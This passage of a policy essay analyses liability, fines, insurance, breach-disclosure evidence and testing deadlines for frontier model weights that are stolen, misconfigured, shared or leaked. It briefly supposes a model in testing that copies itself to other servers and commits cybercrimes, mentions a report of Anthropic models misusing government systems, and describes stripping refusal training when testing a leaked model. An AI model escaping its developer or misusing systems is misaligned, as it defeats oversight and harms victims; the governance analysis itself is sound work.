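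Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, because the danger comes from misuse. They can treat storage differently. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, and damaged buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable despite the thieves' crime. But it reasoned that an explosion at the site was the very danger that storing explosives creates. The harm from leaked weights happens elsewhere, as it would if thieves carried off dynamite and used it in another city, and the ruling doesn't cover that situation.

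Ramakrishnan also objects that, even if a legislature wrote the rule, someone would have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without help probably qualifies, but it is unclear whether the ability to find bugs in complicated code does. If the model was untested, a court would have to decide this after the theft.

The article's main objection is that AI benefits many people who don't pay for it. If developers must pay for every harm but can't charge for every benefit, they may hold back useful abilities, such as medical advice. Weil's answer is to subsidize the benefits separately, which Ramakrishnan considers impractical for a technology with so many uses. I find the objection persuasive for released models but much weaker for stolen ones. Nobody benefits from a theft, and a developer can reduce its liability for theft by storing fewer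 copies of the weights, guarding them better or not training the model at all, but not by making its chatbot refuse more questions. Of the measures that work, only not training the model would deprive the public of much.

### The EU's product liability directive

Victims in Europe will soon be able to rely on a form of strict liability, though it will rarely help those harmed by models stolen before launch. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

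Several of its rules would help the patient's family. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, so the developer couldn't use the gang's crime to reduce its own liability.

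But under Article 11 a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. Placing on the market means much the same as in the AI Act, so a theft is equally hard to treat as one.

Two rulings on the previous directive, from 1985, which had a similar defense for producers that had not put a product "into circulation", support the developer. *Veedfald* (2001) concerned a donated kidney that became unusable after a Danish hospital flushed it with a defective fluid made by another hospital's laboratory. The owner of both hospitals argued that the fluid had never been in circulation. The Court of Justice rejected that argument, but explained that the defense was mainly for cases where someone other than the producer takes the product out of the manufacturing process, or uses it against the producer's wishes, for example before it is finished.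 Thieves who take an untested model remove it from that process and use it against the developer's wishes.

In *O'Byrne* (2006), the Court considered when the time limit began for suing over a vaccine that a French company had sent to its British subsidiary. It held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the producer's manufacturing process and enters a marketing process in the form in which it is offered to the public. Weights stolen during testing have left the manufacturing process but never entered a marketing process.

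The Court interprets the defense narrowly. In *Veedfald*, it treated the fluid as in circulation although the owner had never sold it to anyone. Under the new directive, a product is put into service when it is first used in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A developer whose European staff already used the model for ordinary business may therefore have lost the defense before the theft. A developer whose employee uploaded the weights to a public repository by mistake may also have lost it. If the developer launches the model in June, after a theft in March, the family could argue that the model is now on the market. The developer would reply that it never supplied the stolen copy. That seems the better argument, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

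Even without the defense, the family would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model that is good at finding security flaws may be working as intended. The developer stored it badly, but that doesn't necessarily make the model defective.

The family may have a stronger claim against the company that sold the hospital its software. If the gang got in through a flaw that made the software unsafe, the seller did place a defective product on the market, and the gang's crime doesn't excuse it. The hospital can't claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes.

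The family would usually have to sue the AI developer under the negligence law of its own country. In Germany, for example, breaking a law meant to protect other people can itself create liability, so a court there might have to decide whether the AI Act's security duty counts as such a law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

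## What penalties and liability for leaks would lead developers to do

Fines and damages come after a leak, when nobody can recall the weights, so they prevent harm only if the prospect of paying changes what developers do beforehand. A developer might improve its security, but it might also decide that paying is cheaper, keep quiet about thefts, or deny access to the people who test its models.

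### How much a developer would spend on security

Economists usually assume that a company spends on safety until the next dollar saves it less than a dollar of its own expected losses. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses this as minimizing x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident does. Society is best off where this sum is lowest. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the same level of spending. If it expects to pay less than h, it will tend to spend too little.

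The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a harmful leak costs society $5 billion, and a developer can choose among four levels of extra security spending each year.

| Extra spending | Yearly probability of a harmful leak | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $250 million | $250 million |
| $10 million | 3% | $150 million | $160 million |
| $40 million | 1.5% | $75 million | $115 million |
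| $150 million | 1% | $50 million | $200 million |

The total is lowest when the developer spends $40 million. The first $10 million prevents $100 million of expected harm, and the next $30 million prevents another $75 million. Spending another $110 million, for $150 million in all, would prevent only $25 million more of expected harm. Even a developer that spends the right amount therefore has a 1.5 percent chance of a harmful leak each year.

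The developer's choice depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. The next table shows the developer's own expected yearly costs, in millions of dollars, if it always pays after a harmful leak and loses nothing else.

| Rule | Spend nothing | Spend 10 | Spend 40 | Spend 150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty per leak | 0.05 | 10.03 | 40.02 | 150.01 | Nothing |
| $30 million penalty per leak | 1.5 | 10.9 | 40.45 | 150.3 | Nothing |
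| Strict liability for all harm | 250 | 160 | 115 | 200 | $40 million |
| Strict liability, $1 billion of assets to lose | 50 | 40 | 55 | 160 | $10 million |
| Negligence, with due care set at $40 million | 250 | 160 | 40 | 150 | $40 million |

The two penalties are realistic, since they match New York's current maximum for a first violation and the earlier example under SB 1047. Neither would change the developer's budget. The developer would buy the cheapest improvement only if the penalty exceeded $500 million per leak, and would spend $40 million only if it exceeded $2 billion. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover reaches $2 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $67 billion or more.

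Much smaller fines could work if they punished weak security itself rather than leaks. If an auditor were certain to notice that the developer had skipped the $40 million of measures, a fine slightly above $40 million a year would be enough, because the developer would pay it every year it skipped them. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day would exceed $40 million in 41 days. Such fines only work if somebody checks and the developer's framework promises the measures.

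### Why full liability may still fall short

Under strict liability, a developer with $1 billion to lose spends too little on preventing leaks because a $5 billion judgment would cost it only $1 billion. A party that cannot pay the full amount a court orders is called "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

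The problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes due care avoids liability entirely, while under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. In the example, the developer needs more than $2 billion of assets before strict liability leads it to spend $40 million, but only more than $1 billion under negligence.

Doubts about who caused the harm have the same effect as a lack of assets. If victims can trace only one harmful leak in five to the developer, it expects to pay $1 billion per leak and spends $10 million. It would also spend $10 million if it wrongly believed that every probability in the table was a fifth of the true figure. Developers are quite likely to make that kind of mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence and the race for market share among the reasons AI developers take too little care. Trout works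 for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

Negligence has a weakness too, because a court has to find the right standard. If judges settle on $10 million because that is what rivals spend, the developer will spend $10 million and no more. If they demand $150 million, it will spend $40 million and accept being negligent, since its expected cost of $115 million is still less than $150 million. Strict liability only requires a court to measure the harm, but negligence also requires it to know how much each precaution reduces the risk, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about that for the strongest attackers.

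### The developer's own interest in secrecy

A developer has reasons to guard its weights even without a law. For many providers the trained model is the entire product, as *CloakLM* points out, so a competitor with a stolen copy could wipe out their advantage. If a leak would cost the developer in the example $1 billion in lost business, it would spend $10 million even without a law, and adding a $30 million penalty would make no difference. If the leak would cost it more than $2 billion, it would spend the full $40 million out of self-interest alone.

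This interest is strongest against thieves who compete with the developer, and they are not necessarily the most dangerous. A rival that sells the stolen model at half the price takes a lot of the developer's revenue but may harm the public very little, while a gang that uses the weights to attack hospitals takes almost no customers away. If thieves redistribute the model at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns they could, much of the damage would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call such harm an externality. According to *Cybersecurity*, published by the French data protection authority CNIL, externalities are why companies left to themselves invest too little in security.

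Some untested models are also worth almost nothing to the developer, perhaps because it abandoned them after alarming early results or because a better model was already in training. Their weights could still be very useful to an attacker. Deleting them would be the cheapest precaution, but researchers often want to keep old models for comparison.

Stolen weights in general could lose commercial value. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which training stays at roughly the scale of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times more computing power to run their models. A thief would then save only the cost of training the model, which falls about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay the high running costs. Developers would therefore have less commercial reason to protect their weights. The danger from a theft would also fall, but probably more slowly,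 because running costs matter far more to someone serving millions of customers than to a state planning one attack.

### Responses other than better security

Treating a leak as a release would give developers a reason to test earlier. A developer that finishes its assessment in March instead of May has two fewer months in which a theft would put it in breach. If the weights were stolen, the authorities would also find out sooner what the model could do. But liability for harm can have the opposite effect. A test showing that a model can attack power grids is evidence that the developer could foresee such an attack, so its lawyers may prefer a later test or a vaguer report, unless courts treat the delay itself as careless. Trout notes that insurers in other industries have sometimes encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information.

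**Keeping fewer copies** of the weights is one of the cheapest ways to reduce the risk of theft, but negligence law does little to encourage it. Shavell explains that courts look at how carefully a company does something and seldom at how often it does it. A developer that guards each of 20 copies properly therefore pays nothing for the extra risk of having 20. Strict liability makes the developer take that risk into account. But a developer cutting copies may first remove access for people who bring in no revenue, such as its own safety researchers.

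**Giving outside evaluators less access** is the most worrying response, because it works against the testing these laws are meant to encourage. If giving a copy to an independent laboratory raised the yearly probability of a harmful leak by a tenth of a percentage point, the added risk would cost the developer an expected $5 million a year under full strict liability. The developer would have a strong reason to refuse, since the laboratory's findings mostly benefit the public and may be bad for the company.

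Defenders of strict liability can reply that a developer can refuse to hand over a copy of the weights and still allow testing, since evaluators can often work remotely or on its premises. That is true of many tests, but it lets the developer decide how much the evaluators can see. Making the evaluator liable instead wouldn't help much, because a small nonprofit could never pay $5 billion and would probably turn down the work. A negligence rule works better here because the developer pays only if it chose or supervised the evaluator carelessly, so careful cooperation costs it little more than the vetting.

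Publishing the weights becomes more attractive if a law imposes liability for leaks but not for deliberate releases. Under full strict liability, the developer in the example expects to pay $115 million a year to keep its weights private. If it publishes them, it avoids both the security bill and the liability. The EU code creates a weaker version of this incentive because its security commitment ends when the weights are publicly available for download.

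A developer is unlikely to give away its best model to save $115 million. Publishing is also a release, so the developer would first have to complete any assessment that the law requires. Both deterrents are weaker for a model that earns very little. A legislature could remove the incentive to publish by making a developer at least as liable for harm from weights it publishes as for harm from weights it loses.

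**Training fewer dangerous models.** Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million a year after all costs except security and leaks. Due care costs $40 million a year and still leaves $75 million in expected harm, so on these figures nobody should train the model. Under strict liability, the developer would bear both amounts and lose $15 million a year, so it wouldn't train the model. Under negligence, it would pay only for due care, keep $60 million, and leave the expected harm to the victims. This illustrates a standard result in Shavell's survey, that negligence leads to the right amount of care but too much of the risky activity.

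Strict liability can stop a developer from training a worthwhile model because, as Ramakrishnan points out, a developer can't charge for all of a model's benefits. If the benefits it can't charge for are worth $50 million a year, the model is worth $150 million in total and somebody should train it, but strict liability would still stop the developer. Strict liability could also shift dangerous training toward the developers least able to pay for a leak, because a start-up with few assets has less to lose than a large company.

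### Whether insurance would help

Insurance could solve the problem of limited assets, because an insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt the developer. But the developers that most need cover have the least reason to buy it. Shavell imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they could never have paid themselves. For a developer with $1 billion that might cause $5 billion of harm, the figure is 80%.

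A government could make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), whether that improves security depends on what the insurer can observe. In the example, a fair premium for $5 billion of cover is $150 million if the developer spends $10 million on security, and $75 million if it spends $40 million. If the insurer can check the spending, it will set the premium accordingly, and the developer will spend $40 million because that gives it the lowest combined cost of security and insurance. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whatever the developer spends, so the developer has no reason to spend anything.

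Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance can work. Trout cites research on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's study of how bankruptcy and insurance affect drilling, in which an insurance requirement improved outcomes. However, a drilling site is much easier to inspect than an AI developer's network, and insurers have records of many past spills but hardly any of weight leaks.

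Trout thinks insurers can do the most about rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, because customers can at least punish the company by leaving. In one of Trout's examples, which is close to Case D, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. But ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore be uninsured when a foreign state steals its weights, or when a gang uses them to shut down a power grid.

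Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. That would be enough for the leak in the example but not for the worst cases that people fear. Trout concludes that the biggest technology companies could pay such a sum themselves, while many start-ups could not. Those figures date from 2025, and the leading start-ups have since raised far more money.

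Trout prefers a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Governments would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, and would bar them from meeting the requirement through an insurer that a single company owns and controls. Each member of a mutual would have a financial reason to want the others to be secure. But members would have to let an insurer co-owned by their competitors look closely at their defenses, which they would surely resist. If one flaw in widely used software exposed several developers, the mutual could also face all of their claims at once.

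### Hidden breaches and the evidence from data-breach laws

The developer may be the only one who knows about a theft of its weights. If reporting the theft leads to a fine and a lawsuit, it may be tempted to say nothing. Other companies have withheld cyberattacks that outsiders later discovered. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared these attacks with ones that companies disclosed. Share prices fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, but by only 0.7 percent after a disclosed one. The obvious explanation is that managers keep quiet about the worst attacks. The researchers suggest that regulators consider tighter disclosure rules.

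In 2003, California became the first American state to require companies to disclose breaches of personal data, and by 2018 every state had such a law. Legislators hoped that people would protect themselves once they knew of a breach, and that companies would invest in security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing one. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that already had a law with those that did not.

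Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, studied the laws' effect using identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. Stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue, worked no better than weaker ones.

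Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft because counts of breaches are misleading. A disclosure law reveals breaches that companies would once have kept secret, so the number of known breaches can rise even if security improves. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) examined the number of breaches and the number of records exposed from 2005 to 2019, and found no decrease in either. More disclosure could have hidden some real improvement. But they also found that identity theft fell only in the early years of the laws, up to 2010, with no significant change over the whole period. Some other researchers have found that breaches did fall after states passed these laws, so the question isn't settled.

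*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) looks more directly at what companies do, through records of the web server software that 213,810 companies used. Old versions of this software often have known security flaws. After California passed its disclosure law, companies based there ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been. The difference was about ten days on average and about a month for the most popular websites. The effect was modest, as Murciano-Goroff says.

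Fines may do more than disclosure to increase investment in security. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2022) studied two changes in how Britain's data protection regulator enforced the law, measuring companies' investment by their hiring of cybersecurity staff. Companies invested more when fines became frequent, and more still when very large fines became possible. This is roughly what the economic model predicts, because both changes raise the expected cost of poor security.

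University of East Anglia researchers found that American companies subject to the EU's GDPR, which carries large fines, were less likely to report a breach after enforcement began. The fall was mainly in reports of hacking and malware. The researchers think better security may explain it, which is plausible, but larger fines also give companies a stronger reason to keep breaches secret. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart by studying only reported breaches.

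Bad publicity seems to be a weak punishment. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations found that the average company's brand power rose by 22 percent after a data breach, perhaps because the breach made more people aware of the company. Only the largest breaches damaged the brand. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach that exposed over 47 million customer records, yet a year later its quarterly profits were up 47 percent, according to Romanosky and colleagues.

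### How far this applies to weights

Two differences suggest that similar laws would work better for weights. Companies lose little when somebody steals their customers' data, while a developer whose weights are stolen may lose its main product, so it already wants good security and may need less outside pressure. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them, which it couldn't do with 213,810 companies.

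The other differences are less encouraging. After a breach of personal data, customers can cancel their cards or freeze their credit, which is much of the reason for telling them. No one can disable a stolen model that way. A hospital that learns of the theft can patch its systems faster, but it doesn't know whether or when it will be a target.

An average improvement of a few percent is also worth less when a single failure can be irreversible. A 6 percent drop in identity theft across thousands of companies and millions of customers is a real benefit, even though most breaches still happen. If a reporting law reduced the developer's 5 percent chance of a harmful leak by the same proportion, the chance would only fall to 4.7 percent. That would save about $15 million a year in expected harm, which probably justifies the paperwork, but spending $40 million on security would save $175 million.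 None of the studies can show how these laws affect the probability of a rare catastrophe, because their data cover only common events.

Reporting duties may lead developers to spend too much on detecting leaks and too little on preventing them. Companies that must report breaches do this in the theoretical model from *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015). Detection is very valuable while thieves are still copying the weights, but once they have a full copy, it only gives the authorities some warning.

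### Safe harbors for prompt reporting

A safe harbor reduces or cancels a company's penalty if the company meets a condition, such as reporting a theft within 72 hours. The simplest version would cancel the fine for any developer that reports in time. This would produce more reports, but it would also let careless developers escape the fine.

A partial discount has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the fine for a careless leak is $500 million, and the state has a one-in-five chance of discovering a theft the developer hides. The expected fine for hiding it is then $100 million, so the developer will report the theft only if the fine for a reported leak is below that. But in the earlier example, a penalty has to exceed $500 million to change the security budget. A discount large enough to get developers to report leaks would therefore remove the incentive to prevent them.

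The state can avoid this trade-off by punishing concealment more heavily instead of punishing reported leaks more lightly. With the same one-in-five chance of discovery, it could keep the penalty for a reported leak at $500 million and fine developers more than $2.5 billion for a hidden one. But it would have to prove that the developer knew about the theft, and a developer that keeps no logs can truthfully say that it didn't. The state would therefore also need to require developers to look for thefts.

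Safe harbors in data-breach law show that companies adopt the specific protection that earns them an exemption. Many states don't require a company to notify anyone if the stolen data were encrypted. Murciano-Goroff describes research by Miller and Tucker, who found that companies encrypted more of their data in states with such an exemption. A similar rule would suit model weights well, but it should waive only the fine. The developer should still have to report the theft, because it could be wrong about whether the key is safe, and the authorities should know that somebody is trying to steal weights.

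Murciano-Goroff also cites Sullivan and Maniff, who found that breach laws reduced identity theft more if they capped the civil penalty. One explanation is that companies tell their customers sooner when they face smaller penalties, though a cap may also give them less reason to prevent breaches. That trade-off may be worthwhile for credit card numbers, which banks can replace within days, but it is worse for weights because an early report limits the damage much less.

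Protection from fines won't persuade a developer to report if it is more afraid of being sued. The Commission's position that a serious-incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but investigators can still learn from a report where to look. A legislature could keep reports confidential and bar victims from using them in court. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* notes that critics say prompt public disclosure exposes weaknesses before a company can fix them, and confidentiality would answer that criticism too. But the family in the hospital case might then never learn that anyone had stolen the model.

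The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects a developer's incentive to report a leak. The careful developer in Case A would owe nothing under negligence and could report the theft without much fear if it trusted the courts to recognize its care. Under strict liability, it would face the same $5 billion claim as the developer that left a folder open, and would have just as much reason to stay silent.

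## Requiring tests before a leak or after one

A testing mandate can cover leaks without calling them releases if it makes the tests due at an earlier stage than release. A developer that misses that deadline has broken the rule whether or not anyone steals the model, so no court has to decide whether a theft counts as a release. The deadline could fall at milestones during training, at the first internal use, or when the developer first shares the weights with an outsider.

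Testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples. A toy in storage poses no choking risk, but an AI model can be dangerous before release because thieves can steal it and the developer's staff may already be using it.

### Milestones during training

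A law could require a test each time the computing used in training doubles. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so someone could steal a copy long before the model is finished. Of the three triggers, only the doubling trigger can cover all four cases during training, provided the leak happens after the first milestone.

Testing only when the total computing power used in training doubles can leave long gaps between tests. If a training run lasts 100 days and uses computing power at a steady rate, the last doubling takes from day 50 to day 100, so a copy stolen on day 99 has had almost twice as much training as the last version tested. Also requiring a test at least every 30 days would shorten that gap late in training, when the model is most worth stealing. Companies that signed the EU code have already agreed to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, so for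 them the main change would be the fixed schedule.

The developer can test a saved copy of the model while training continues, but the tests take up staff and chips, and each copy in use needs protection. A full assessment at every milestone would be excessive. A short set of automated tests would be enough, with a longer assessment if the results come close to a danger threshold.

A test showing that an unfinished model is dangerous is more informative than one showing that it is safe. If a half-trained model can break into a well-defended network, the finished one almost certainly can too, and the developer should tighten its security at once. If the half-trained model fails, the reason may only be that it doesn't yet follow instructions well, which developers usually teach late in training. Testers can reduce this problem by briefly fine-tuning the model and giving it hacking tools, as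 a thief would. They then learn roughly what a thief could do with a copy stolen that day, but they still have to test the finished model.

### First internal use

Under this trigger, the assessment is due before staff use the model for ordinary work, much as under SB 1047. The main case for regulating this stage comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report by Charlotte Stix and others. It argues that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, so many of their benefits and risks will begin there.

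Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It also cites an estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

Suppose a developer trains a model for four months, uses it internally for two, and then launches it. A testing requirement triggered by internal use would cover the last two of those six months. Those two months probably carry more than a third of the risk, because thieves would rather have a finished model. But the requirement would miss a model that escapes during its first tests, a copy that a tester leaks before staff start using the model, and any model that the developer abandons without using.

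Internal use may also begin before training ends. Pistillo notes that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training. A test of the first snapshot could soon have been out of date, so a law would have to require another test whenever a later snapshot is much more capable. The law should also exempt only work on the model itself, such as training and evaluating it. A general exemption for research would let a company use an untested model to build its successors, which is one of the uses that most worry people who study internal deployment.

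The main drawback is delay. If the assessment takes two weeks, the company's engineers must work with the previous model for two more weeks, which gives the company a reason to describe early use as "evaluation". A regulator would need some way to check that description. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, which would help regulators with that check.

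The EU's AI Act may already contain a version of this trigger, though Pistillo calls the question open. The better argument starts with the AI *system*, meaning a model plus the software around it. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service for its own use in the Union, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into such a system. Since staff rarely use a model without such software, internal use would normally bring the model under the Act. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover internal use directly, which would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

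Developers have several replies. The same recital exempts purely internal processes, except for the two kinds of internal use that the Commission's guidelines cover. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company could claim this exemption for a model that only does AI research. A company that uses its new model only in California might not be using it "in the Union", although Pistillo suggests that sharing the model's output with European staff could count as use there. Because these questions are open, a legislature that wants the trigger should write it into the law.

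### Sharing with an outsider

A law could instead require the assessment before the developer shares the weights with any outsider, with no exemption for testers. This would cover Case C completely but none of the other cases, because the developer doesn't share the weights when they are stolen, left in an open folder or escape.

Outside testers often help with the assessment, so it is difficult to require a full assessment before they receive a copy of the weights. The law could instead require a short in-house test before a copy leaves the developer's premises and the full assessment later, with the tester's help. Testing through an API or on the premises would not trigger the duty, because the weights stay where they are. A model is often nearly finished when a copy goes to outside testers, so test results from that stage are more informative than those from halfway through training. The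 in-house test should still include a fine-tuned version, since the recipient of a copy can fine-tune it too.

The law would also have to define "outsider" carefully. Many developers train on rented chips in other companies' data centers. If those companies count as outsiders, the assessment would be due before training starts, when there is nothing to test. An exception could cover companies that process the weights without being able to read them.

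| Test due at | A: state thief | B: misconfiguration | C: trusted recipient | D: self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training milestones | Covered after the first milestone | Covered after the first milestone | Covered after the first milestone | Covered after the first milestone |
| First internal use | Only if staff already used the model | Only if staff already used the model | Only if staff used it before the handover | Only if it escaped after staff began using it |
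| Sharing with an outsider | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The triggers work best together, with short tests at milestones, a full assessment before internal use and an in-house check before any handover. But the government could hardly run all of these tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, that would let developers go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, and points out that such a requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity. If five developers each train four models a year, testing every model once takes 20 tests a year, and testing every model at five milestones takes 100. Developers would have to run most of the milestone tests themselves, with the government checking a sample.

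### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal testing program in the Department of Energy. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines "deploy" as an action by the developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system "outside the custody of the developer".

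The definition therefore requires both an act by the developer and access outside its custody. When someone steals the weights or a model copies itself out, the weights leave the developer's custody, but the developer has not acted to provide access. In the open folder case, an employee did act, though probably not to give the public access. This wording supports the voluntary-act reading more clearly than "making available" does. However, it has no exception for evaluation, so giving a copy to an outside tester is a deployment.

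Nobody may deploy a covered system without taking part in the program and giving the Secretary of Energy any requested materials, which can include the weights. The fine is *at least* $1 million per day, whereas the FRONTIER Act caps its fine at that amount.

The duty to take part applies to every covered developer, whether or not it deploys a model, and a company can become a covered developer by taking steps to start a training run. If a company refuses a request for information in March and thieves take the weights in April, it has already broken the rule, even if it never launches the model. But the bill sets no deadline for testing, so a cooperative developer could lose an untested model without violating the bill. The bill also doesn't require developers to secure their weights, and complying with a request for the weights would create another copy to protect.

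*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomed the bill as a foundation for effective governance. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025 as the latest action. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

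### Federal policy in 2026

The United States does not appear to have adopted a binding federal rule on pre-release testing in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. Agencies would get up to 30 days with a model before organizations outside the government received it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The White House finalized the testing framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

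The system may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, calls it de facto licensing and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The White House's Super Intelligence Force carries out an accord with six frontier developers, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

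In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional" but did not say how it would enforce it or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The announcement is broad enough to cover the theft of weights. The June order is less relevant to leaks because its testing period is tied to release.

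The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since it would require tests before internal use. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, and developers would release several generations of models by then.

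### Duties after a leak

Some models will leak before anyone has tested them, whatever the deadline for testing. A law can still require the developer to find out what it has lost and to help the people at risk.

After a leak, the developer should urgently test the version that leaked, which may differ a lot from the one it planned to launch. It should first remove the model's refusal training, because a thief can do so cheaply, and give the model the tools an attacker would use. The first results should come within days and cover the dangers that could arise soonest, such as hacking. Testers should also compare the model with those that anyone can download, since a leak adds little danger if the stolen model is no better. Removing the refusal training creates a version without safeguards, which the developer must keep isolated from its ordinary network.

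**A confidential warning** to the government shouldn't wait for test results. The developer can report the theft within 72 hours and send the results later to help officials decide whom to warn next. If the model is good at breaking into hospital software, the software's makers and the hospitals need to know. If it can help design a dangerous virus, companies that make DNA to order should screen their orders more carefully.

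Making the warning public could show the thieves how valuable their copy is, or attract buyers. But secrecy is pointless once the weights are on a download site, and permanent secrecy would keep victims from learning whom to sue. A law could keep the warning confidential for 90 days and let a court extend that period.

Sharing countermeasures may be the most useful of these duties. The developer still has the model, so it can use it to search widely used software for the flaws that the stolen copy would find, then report them to the companies that can fix them. It can also give security firms samples of malicious code written by the model, so they can recognize attacks, and give hosting sites a way to identify the leaked files.

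The developer has to start preserving evidence at once, because many companies delete access logs automatically after a few weeks. It should keep the logs, its test records and an exact copy of the leaked version. One encrypted copy in offline storage would be enough. If the developer deleted the model out of embarrassment, nobody could test what the thieves have, and a victim would find it harder to prove which model an attacker used.

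### Whether testing a leaked model only documents the harm

Testing a model after it leaks can still help, because most of the harm comes from later attacks and defenders can use the time before them. Critics could object that such a test comes too late, since it can't take the model away from the thieves and only shows how bad the loss was, but that would be right only if the leak itself were the harm.

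In the hospital example, criminals steal the weights in March and attack in September. If tests in April show that the model can exploit a flaw in the hospital's file-sharing software, the software's maker could issue a fix in May and the hospital could install it in June, closing that route before the attack. Without the tests, the maker might not learn of the flaw until September.

The objection is stronger if the thieves attack within days, if the hospital doesn't install the fix, or if the danger is biological and no quick defense exists. A capable thief may also train the model further, so that the developer's tests understate the threat. This is a good reason to require tests before a leak as well. A developer that assessed the model in February can tell the government what to prepare for as soon as it discovers the theft, instead of weeks later.

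Testing can also show that a leak is not very dangerous. Officials can then save their warnings for leaks that warrant them, and hospitals are more likely to act on a warning if they don't receive one after every theft.

### Why recall powers do little

The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. This power comes from product law. A car recall works because the manufacturer knows who bought its cars and the owners want the fault repaired. A developer has no list of the people who hold stolen weights, and those people want to keep them. Even if 990 of 1,000 people who had downloaded a model deleted it after a recall, any of the ten remaining holders could post the files again.

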